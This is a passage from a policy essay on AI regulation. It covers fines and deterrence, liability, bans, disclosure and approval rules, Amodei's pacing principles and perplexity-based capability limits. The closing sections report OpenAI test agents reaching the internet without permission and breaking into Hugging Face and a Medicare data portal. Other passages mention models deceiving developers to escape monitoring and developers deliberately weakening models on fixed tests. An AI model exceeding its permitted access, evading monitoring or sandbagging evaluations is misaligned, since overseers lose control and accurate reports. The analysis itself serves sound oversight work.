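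A company's managers might react in the same way. Suppose a breach would gain the company 1.5, but its managers would give up 2 to avoid committing one. They comply without a law. If a new law adds an expected penalty of 1 and the managers come to see it as the price of a breach, they may stop caring about the ethical rule itself. A breach then brings a net gain of 0.5, so they commit it. This matters most when the expected penalty is small, because one that exceeds the whole gain deters even managers without scruples. The day-care experiment can't show that corporate managers would think this way, but it is a reason not to assume that a small fine is better than none.

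A second difficulty is that a company can't lose more than it has. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell explains why this weakens lawsuits as a deterrent. A company with $1 billion in assets might have a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A $50 million precaution that removes the danger is worth taking, because it prevents an average loss of $100 million. But the company can lose only its $1 billion, so its average loss is $10 million, and it saves $40 million on average by skipping the precaution.

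A fine for skipping the precaution avoids much of this problem because the authority doesn't have to wait for a disaster. If inspections are frequent, the fine can be much smaller than a fine for harm, which has to be enormous because disasters are rare. For example, if inspectors catch half of the companies that skip the precaution, a fine of just over $100 million is enough, and this company could pay it.

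A company with a high valuation may still be unable to pay its victims. Suppose investors value a company at $1 billion, but it later goes bankrupt and its only remaining asset is its product, which sells for $20 million. If a court has awarded victims $100 million, they can collect at most a fifth of that, and less if they have to share the money with other creditors. The buyer can keep the product running even after the company that the victims sued is gone.

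A penalty can also come too late to deter a breach, because companies value money now more than the same amount later. If a company discounts future costs by 20 percent a year, a fine of 4 that it is certain to pay in four years is worth only 1.9 today. A delay of about 19 months is enough to reduce the fine's present value to the required 3, and any longer delay takes it below that. Procedures that protect companies from mistaken fines can easily take that long. In the EU, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before deciding, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

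In a race for a decisive lead, the winner can pay a fine from its winnings, and a loser may have no money left to pay one. This weakens deterrence more than discounting does. Basing the maximum fine on turnover partly corrects for this. EU competition law uses turnover from the year before the decision, so a company that has taken over the market by then faces a higher maximum. But a late fine doesn't give a careful rival its customers back, so an order that delays the release can be more useful than a larger fine afterwards.

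Finally, the people who decide to break the law may not bear the cost. A product manager who receives a $5 million bonus for releasing on time keeps it if the company pays a $900 million fine three years later, unless the contract allows the company to reclaim it. The shareholders bear the fine, and the manager may have left by then. A founder who owns 10 percent of the company would lose about $90 million in share value from the same fine. The formula describes companies run by large owners better than those run by managers whose pay depends on this year's launch.

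### Penalties other than fines

Each alternative to a corporate fine deals with some of these problems and leaves others.

| Penalty | Advantage over a corporate fine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability to victims | Grows with the harm and needs no regulator | Stops at the company's assets and comes after the harm |
| Personal liability | Reaches the people who decide | Courts must identify who was responsible |
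| Withdrawal of a licence | Takes away future profits and can stop a danger quickly | Also hurts customers, so regulators may hesitate |
| Loss of market access | Removes the advantage of an early release in that market | Leaves other markets open |

One clear advantage of liability over regulation is that a court doesn't need to know in advance which precautions are best. The company usually knows more about its product than a regulator does, and the prospect of paying for harm gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Shavell considers regulation better where companies couldn't pay for the harm or where victims probably wouldn't sue, for instance because many people each suffered a little or the cause is hard to trace. Both conditions apply to some AI risks. If someone uses several models to plan an attack, the victims may never find out which one helped. Shavell concludes that society generally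 needs regulation to set a minimum and liability to give companies a reason to do more. Compulsory insurance could extend liability beyond a company's own assets, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

New York's law gives victims no right to sue over violations, though they can still sue under other laws. It also leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalties in SB 53.

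If one breach in ten is caught, a personal fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the manager with the $5 million bonus. Few managers could pay that, so fines have the same limit for them as for Shavell's company. A court can impose prison or a ban from senior positions regardless of a person's wealth. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already allows up to 20 years in prison for a chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts. A similar rule for AI could require an executive to certify that the network test was complete before release. This would make the responsible person easy to identify, but it could also lead executives to avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to certify.

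A regulator that can withdraw a licence doesn't need to calculate how much a company gained from a breach. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987, its owner lost income for as long as the plant stayed shut. New York's law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. That is a little like a licence, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no evidence that the model is safe. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

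The EU has gone further. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the imaginary developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, all from one model, withdrawing that model for six months would cost it $3 billion in sales, although it would save the cost of serving those customers. If it ignored the request, it would face a fine under Article 101 of at most 3 percent of turnover. For a developer willing to defy the Commission, staying on the European market could therefore be worth more than the fine.

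Daily payments are better suited to a continuing breach. The 2026 amendments to the Act introduced them for certain operators that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, the office may charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that an operator fails to obey an order. For a company with turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is about $4.1 million a day, or $173 million over the six weeks of the network test. The total grows until the company complies, so it can't treat the penalty as a one-time fee. But defying the order is still profitable if it brings in more than $4.1 million a day in extra profit.

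A harsher penalty can deter less than a milder one, because officials may be reluctant to impose it. If an authority imposed a $900 million fine for half of all breaches, the expected penalty would be $450 million. Closing the business might cost the company $4.5 billion, but if the authority did so for only 5 percent of breaches, the expected penalty would be $225 million. Hospitals, banks and government departments that depend on a model would have reasons to oppose a shutdown. Companies are more likely to believe each threat if the authority can start with a fine, move to daily payments and then suspend the model.

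### When a safety rule backfires

The calculation so far assumes that the rule behind the penalty is a good one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum standard can make products less safe even if every company obeys it. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and makes it safe to some degree. An application builder adapts it, for example for use in hospitals, and can make it safer still. The two share the revenue.

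In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results.

| | No law | Minimum of 0.49 for the builder only | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety the builder adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
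| Safety of the finished product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Builder's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a law, the companies reach a safety level of 0.5. Requiring the builder to reach at least 0.49 can make the product slightly less safe, even though it already exceeds that minimum. The developer can now add nothing, knowing that the law will make the builder do the work. The builder complies because it still makes a tiny profit, but it stops at exactly 0.49, and the developer earns more than before.

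With minimum standards for both companies, safety doubles and each earns a third more than it would without a law. A promise alone couldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had done its share, the builder would earn more by adding less safety than it had promised, and the developer would know this from the start. The law lets the two companies rely on each other, as it did for A and B. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation here as a commitment device, and suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for it.

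Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for builders backfires however the companies divide the revenue, provided each receives a share. The proof assumes that safety is the product's only quality, but they find the same effect in numerical examples that add performance. In one example with three application builders, regulating only the builders makes two of the three products less safe. A standard can't backfire this way if it is at least as high as the safety the companies would reach without it. A legislature could therefore avoid the problem with a stricter rule for builders, but only if it knew how safe their products would otherwise be.

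The model rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that companies always obey the rule or leave the market, so the model doesn't test whether a penalty is large enough. The second, made in the simplest version, is that safer products also earn more, which may not be true when customers can't see the dangers. The result is therefore useful as a warning about where to place a rule, but not as an estimate of how well the rule would work. The EU AI Act sets duties and fines for both model providers and those who build or use AI systems, while SB 53 covers only developers. In the example with three builders, regulating the developer alone makes all three products slightly safer, but the least safe one is still less safe than when the law covers both the developer and the builders.

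Penalties can also discourage innovation that is worth its risks. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions to the group's earlier race model. In the earlier example, developers as a group did better by being careful when the risk of a setback was above 33 percent, but care spread only when the risk was above 78 percent. In the new model, a careful developer can slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research, but doing so also slows the careful developer.

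If the sanction is strong enough to stop the rival completely and the prize is very large, careful development spreads whenever the risk is above 33 percent. The sanction thus brings what each developer does fully into line with what is good for developers as a group. But in the case that Han and colleagues solve exactly, the careful developer loses as much speed as its rival, so both stop. A government that imposed the sanction would not have to stop its own research, which is one advantage of public enforcement over punishment by competitors.

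When the risk is below 33 percent, the same sanctions do damage. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that punishing every careless developer reduces carelessness in the middle range of risk, but also suppresses fast development where the risk is low enough for developers to gain from speed. The model overstates this loss because it leaves out harm to people outside the race. Still, a law that treats a trivial risk like a serious one can delay useful products while adding very little safety.

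Han and colleagues examine two ways to avoid this. The first rewards careful developers by helping them work faster, which encourages safe conduct without slowing innovation in several of the cases studied. A government could do this by offering public computing power to developers that pass an inspection. The second punishes only developers that break a voluntary commitment. In Han's account, this greatly reduces carelessness in the middle range without suppressing fast development where the risk is low.

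SB 53 comes close to that second approach because it punishes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. Unlike the developers in the model, large companies in California can't avoid the penalty by declining to make a commitment, since the law requires each to publish a framework. They can still decide how much that framework promises.

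## What the law could forbid or require

A legislature can set the minimum itself instead of leaving it to each developer's framework. It can ban particular uses of AI, require procedures such as testing and reporting, require approval before a model is released, or limit how capable models may become and how quickly.

Any of these rules can fail in ways that a larger fine won't fix. An inspector may be unable to tell a breach from compliance, a company may follow the wording but defeat the purpose, or the rule may stop legitimate work. Avoiding one failure often makes another more likely. In the network-test example, lawmakers could replace the vague word "adequate" with a list of 40 tasks. An inspector could then check compliance easily, but a developer could train its model to do badly on those 40 tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. If the law instead covered every task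 that might reveal a danger, a company with a harmless translation model could spend months on irrelevant tests.

### Bans on particular uses

The EU's AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, predictions that a person will commit a crime based only on profiling, and manipulation that causes significant harm. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

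The ban on scraping faces is fairly easy to apply, because a company's records should show how it collected its pictures. The ban on reading workers' emotions is harder. The European Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to track whether its customers sound angry but not whether its employees do, although the same software can analyse both. The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. An employer that switched to analysing its workers' written messages could learn much the same thing and stay within the law.

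On 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act began to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material of children, according to the Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. An inspector can test a nudification app in minutes with a photograph of a consenting colleague. But the worst scandal of this kind, in early 2026, involved xAI's general-purpose chatbot, Grok, which users used to undress women in photographs posted online. A ban on only the apps sold for this purpose would not have covered Grok, while a ban on every system capable of producing such images could remove most image editors from the market. The European Parliament's negotiating position therefore exempted systems with effective safeguards. That spares ordinary editors, but inspectors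 then have to judge how effective the safeguards are, which takes longer than testing a nudification app.

In many countries, a tester who makes a model produce an illegal image of child abuse commits a crime. In 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised developers and child-safety organisations test models for such material. Without an exception like that, a ban can prevent the testing that would help companies comply with it.

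Bans on particular uses of AI mostly restrict the companies and officials who apply it. They do little about a race between developers, because a developer can skip a safety test without violating any of these bans.

### Duties to test, disclose and report

Procedural duties apply to the developer directly. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

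California's SB 53 applies at ten times as much computing, 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills moved away from liability towards this kind of transparency after the governor vetoed SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

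An inspector can easily tell whether a company published a report on time. Judging the report's quality is harder, and even a good report may not change what the company does. If the network test shows that the model can break into a bank, the developer could publish that result in California and release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbids it. European law also requires the developer to reduce risks, but an inspector must then decide how much reduction is enough.

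These laws also have a loophole in how they define an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company whose weights were stolen would therefore have no duty to report the theft until somebody got hurt. But the law does count a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft's definition did not require actual harm, but it left out deception. A legislature could close both gaps by combining the definitions.

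A much broader definition would cause problems too. If companies had to report every strange output, the few important reports might get lost among thousands. Attackers can also learn from public reports how to repeat an incident. Amodei has proposed that companies disclose serious incidents but give the sensitive details only to regulators or independent evaluators.

Legislators could make self-reporting more reliable by requiring outside tests. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, but the House version omits it. The two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan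 introduced in July combined independent audits with incident reports, risk frameworks and model cards (short public descriptions of a model). The duties varied with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

A more basic problem is that a test written into a statute may be obsolete before the statute takes effect. Outside testers could help with this too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for this reason in a statement published by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The verifiers could replace the 40 tasks in the network test whenever developers learned to train for them. But competition could also make verifiers lenient. Before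 the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning the verifiers.

### Approval before release

An approval rule would require a company to get permission before releasing a model, as makers of drugs and aircraft must, whereas a company with only procedural duties may release its model unless somebody stops it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed modeling AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

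Amodei had opposed such rules a few years earlier, for reasons that sceptics of regulation still give. Regulators often know too little about an industry to make good trade-offs, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. People can also rarely foresee a technology's effects until it has spread too far to control easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei thought a law passed in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He therefore supported transparency laws first, so that legislators could learn what to regulate, and now thinks they have learned enough. His argument is convincing for cyberattacks, where models have already done damage, but less so for loss of control, where experts still disagree about what would make a good test.

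Three proposals before the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by Transformer, an AI policy publication.

| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Power to block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
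| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | How safe is safe enough, which the regulator must work out |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act already let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. If Congress gives an agency that power without setting a safety standard, a developer can't know in advance what will get its model blocked, and a court may struggle to judge whether the agency acted reasonably.

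Under an approval rule, an inspector has almost nothing to argue about, since a company either has approval or doesn't. The agency that grants approval has to make the hard judgment about safety, and it needs people who can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for such a rule, warns that approval will bind only to the extent that the testing agency's staff and tools can keep up with new models. That agency is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The commentary adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

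The workload need not be large. If five developers each release four models a year and every review takes one team six weeks, the agency needs 120 team-weeks a year, or three teams. If every monthly update counts as a new model, the agency needs seven. Companies would therefore lobby for a narrow definition of a new model, and might then release a large improvement as a series of small updates.

If the law required approval only at release, a developer could also keep its best model to itself and use it internally without approval. A model that speeds up research might be worth more inside the company than on the market, so such a rule could encourage secrecy that regulators should worry about. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test. The European law has a similar weakness, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model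 reaches the market, and a company can argue that this exemption covers such an accident.

This system would delay legitimate work, and regulatory delays can be long. Amodei writes in his essay that a typical drug takes seven to eight years to pass through regulators in the United States or Europe, and he wants them to move faster. An AI agency could develop the same habits he criticises in the drug agencies. He argues that regulators should worry more about risk from AI itself and more about delay in the fields it improves. That explains why he wants different policies, but it doesn't explain how to keep an AI agency fast. Officials could also abuse the power to block a model by favouring some companies over others, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its dispute with the Trump administration. Amodei would restrict the power to his four dangers and require protections against political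 favouritism.

### Amodei's five principles

By November, Amodei wanted the law to cover models before their release. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
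2. A government agency, or testers that it licenses, examines frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block either a release or an internal training run, through a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators check that safety practices work as the company describes them, much as supervisors do at banks.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait starts at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency can lengthen it substantially.
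5. An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. That goes much further than the release test Amodei proposed in June. It would prevent a company from keeping a dangerous model for its own use, which a release test would allow. But officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using forecasts from smaller models and tests during training, so they would sometimes stop a run that would have turned out harmless.

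The waiting period is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human understanding or intervention. Companies have used AI for years to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently, and Amodei sees no sharp boundary between those uses and the dangerous extreme. A waiting period makes it unnecessary to draw one, because the inspector needs only the date training ended and a record of what the company has used the model for since. Most ordinary work can continue with the previous model.

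If the wait applies only to "significantly" more capable models, a company could still try to avoid it by training five models in a row, each only slightly better than the last. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. Anthropic's own 14-day version of the rule allows safety and security work from the first day, and a company could exploit such an exemption by describing capability research as safety research. This would be harder to stop, because many techniques improve both safety and capability.

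Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the voluntary version achieves almost nothing. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to escape human control, so six 14-day waits would delay this by 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days, if no progress happened while companies waited. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei rejects stopping because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Those who share Häggström's view of the danger will find even the legal version far too weak, and they are right that it only delays the danger. The value of that delay depends on what safety researchers can do with a year.

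Amodei also opposes two changes that would weaken the legal minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not alone protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. If liability remains, a developer that passes every required test still has a reason not to ignore an obvious hazard.

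Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's account of how competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that he should design the remedy, because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. That doubt is reasonable, but a capability threshold would stop the leading developer first, so it would restrict Anthropic more than most of its rivals as long as Anthropic stays ahead. A company that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for paperwork that small rivals couldn't afford.

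### Limiting capability, and how to measure it

In September Amodei suggested slowing the frontier by either capping the computing power that companies use for capability research or setting capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap on computing is easier to inspect, since chips and electricity meters are physical things. But a company that learns to train the same model with half the computing can double its progress without exceeding the cap. A capability threshold avoids this problem, provided somebody can measure capability.

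On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model choosing between two equally likely next words has a perplexity of 2, and a lower number means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

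Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This form of rule is attractive because it ties capability to safety without specifying how to achieve either. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many systems of limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Companies can change the measured loss by changing how they set up the training or format the test. A limit on loss would also encourage them to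 use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his examples, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of capability.

| Model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
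| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A law forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Users saw large improvements in that time, mostly from later training.

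A company could game this limit more easily than an ordinary test, because it would want a bad score, and a bad score is easier to fake than a good one. It could make a strong model look weak by testing it on text in a format the model has rarely seen. Each developer also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic. An inspector could compare one company's models with each other, but could not compare companies until all of them used the same test.

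A limit on loss could still be useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that openly downloadable models whose perplexity stayed the same improved 52 percent as fast as the best models of that kind (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for frontier developers, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap on perplexity, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, particularly if companies responded to a cap by moving all their effort into later training, as Kaplan predicts. The 23 months is therefore better read as the most a cap could achieve.

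Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki also wanted other measurements and Kaplan also wants shared limits. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate several measures at once, but someone must decide what happens when they conflict, and a court will find a single number easier to apply. The proposals differ more on who enforces the limit. Kaplan's post discusses evaluators inside companies, and Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's essay supporting OpenAI's proposal names no outside verifier and no role for government, so the proposal is currently a joint voluntary commitment. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try slowing AI at some point, and worries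 that they will use a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one by then.

### Whose ethics the floor would express

People disagree about ethics, but a law imposes one answer on everybody. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always hold different religious and moral views but can support the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because people are made in God's image, and a utilitarian because it causes suffering. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the strength to do better. The competitor clauses in companies' safety frameworks resemble such a truce, since a company's restraint can end when a rival's does.

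Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, not product safety, and he didn't think that every law needs this kind of consensus. Many people oppose the minimum wage, but employers still have to pay it. However, a rule with support from several moral traditions is more likely to survive a change of government, and other countries are more likely to adopt it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, was an attempt to build on such agreement. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to settle on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and systems that pose as human beings, but the call itself did not fix a list. That made it easier to sign, though people who agree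 that there should be limits may still disagree about what they should cover.

| Possible line | How far agreement goes | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse material of children | Nearly every country treats it as a serious crime | Whether images that involve no real child count |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Most states have joined treaties against biological and chemical weapons | How much legitimate biology a safeguard may block |
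| Surveillance | Many democracies restrict it | What police and intelligence services may do |
| Autonomous weapons | In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks | Whether to ban them, and how to define them |
| Emotional manipulation | Few people defend serious deception | Where persuasion becomes manipulation |

Even people who strongly agree that something should be banned can disagree about what the ban should cover. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, partly because no child had been harmed in making them. A model that refuses every question about viruses would be useless to a vaccine researcher, so people who all oppose bioterrorism can still disagree about a particular safeguard. But legislators can settle these disputes about scope without first persuading anyone that a ban should exist.

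People disagree more deeply about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and governments are among the buyers. The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. Anthropic's dispute with the US government was about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A legal minimum limited to widely accepted rules would not have protected the company, because a rival could lawfully have taken the work.

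Agreement is thus weakest on some of the limits that a company would gain most by breaking. However, almost nobody defends helping terrorists make a virus, and testing for that danger takes weeks, during which a developer can lose its lead. Mass-casualty weapons are therefore the best candidate for a legal minimum, because nearly everyone accepts the standard but competition puts real pressure on it. The case for including sexual abuse material rests more on agreement than on competition, because few established businesses want to be known for selling it.

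Legislatures can act against emotional manipulation even when people agree that it is wrong but disagree about what counts as manipulation. The EU bans AI that deliberately manipulates or deceives people, but only if it materially distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An inspector would have trouble proving this about a companion chatbot that makes a lonely user reluctant to log off. In 2025, California adopted a more modest rule for such chatbots. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. Compliance with this rule is easy to check, but a company could comply and still design the chatbot to be as hard to leave as possible.

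Amodei takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes making them subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, rather than banning them. People who accept these weapons and people who would rather ban them could both support that as a minimum. Some who want a ban will refuse, because they think that regulating the weapons legitimizes them.

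### The danger of a short list

Their worry applies to any legal floor that covers only a few dangers. If the law forbids five things, a company can present a sixth as approved. Its lawyers will say the legislature considered the subject and chose not to act, and employees who object will find it harder to win the argument. The sixth may also be worse than the other five. A list built on wide agreement will tend to leave out whatever powerful governments and companies want to keep doing. The AI Act, for example, excludes military uses.

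A general duty of care handles this problem better than a longer list, because each contested item would lose the law some supporters and no list can include a danger that nobody has thought of. American workplace law, for instance, combines detailed standards with a broad duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure people. That duty applies even when no standard mentions a particular machine, though it is harder to enforce because the inspector must prove that the hazard was recognised.

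Legislators can also require regular reviews of what the law bans. The AI Act obliges the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs to change, and the nudification ban shows that the EU can extend the list. Lawmakers added that ban after the Grok scandal had harmed many people. An annual review can make the next addition quicker, but only if somebody is looking for new dangers before they become scandals.

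How much a short list legitimises what it omits depends mainly on the law around it. If compliance is a complete defence in court, or if the federal list prevents states from adding their own rules, companies can safely treat everything it omits as permitted. If neither is true, a developer that does something harmful but unlisted can still face a lawsuit or a stricter state law. The objection is therefore strong against a list that replaces other law and much weaker against one that adds to it. Even then, it keeps some force for military and intelligence uses, because courts are reluctant to hear such cases and few victims learn which system was involved.

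## How a breach is found and proved in time

Suppose the law requires the network test, but a developer stops it after four of its six weeks and releases the model. The engineers who ran the test know at once, but the regulator may not find out until an employee talks, an auditor asks for the logs or the model causes damage. The regulator must then get the logs, decide whether they prove a breach, hear the developer's defence and impose a penalty that the developer can challenge in court. Meanwhile, the model is on sale, and a rival that finished its own test may be losing customers to it.

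A breach is hardest for outsiders to notice before the model is released. A drug company needs hospitals and patients for its trials, but an unreleased model runs only on computers its developer controls, so nobody else can use it or watch the tests. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but developers may run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that the gap between the best internal models and the best public ones may grow.

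### How long two breaches took to surface

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which the company had not allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July OpenAI responded to a related fault and then resumed testing. The managers who led that response didn't know the significance of what the team had seen in May.

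The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and KQED reported that it involved more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after the threat was over and the FBI already knew.

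Hugging Face, a technology company, caught the intruder itself. The Australian government did not notice when, in June, another OpenAI agent, instructed to research medical spending, got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The company discovered the breach only when the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

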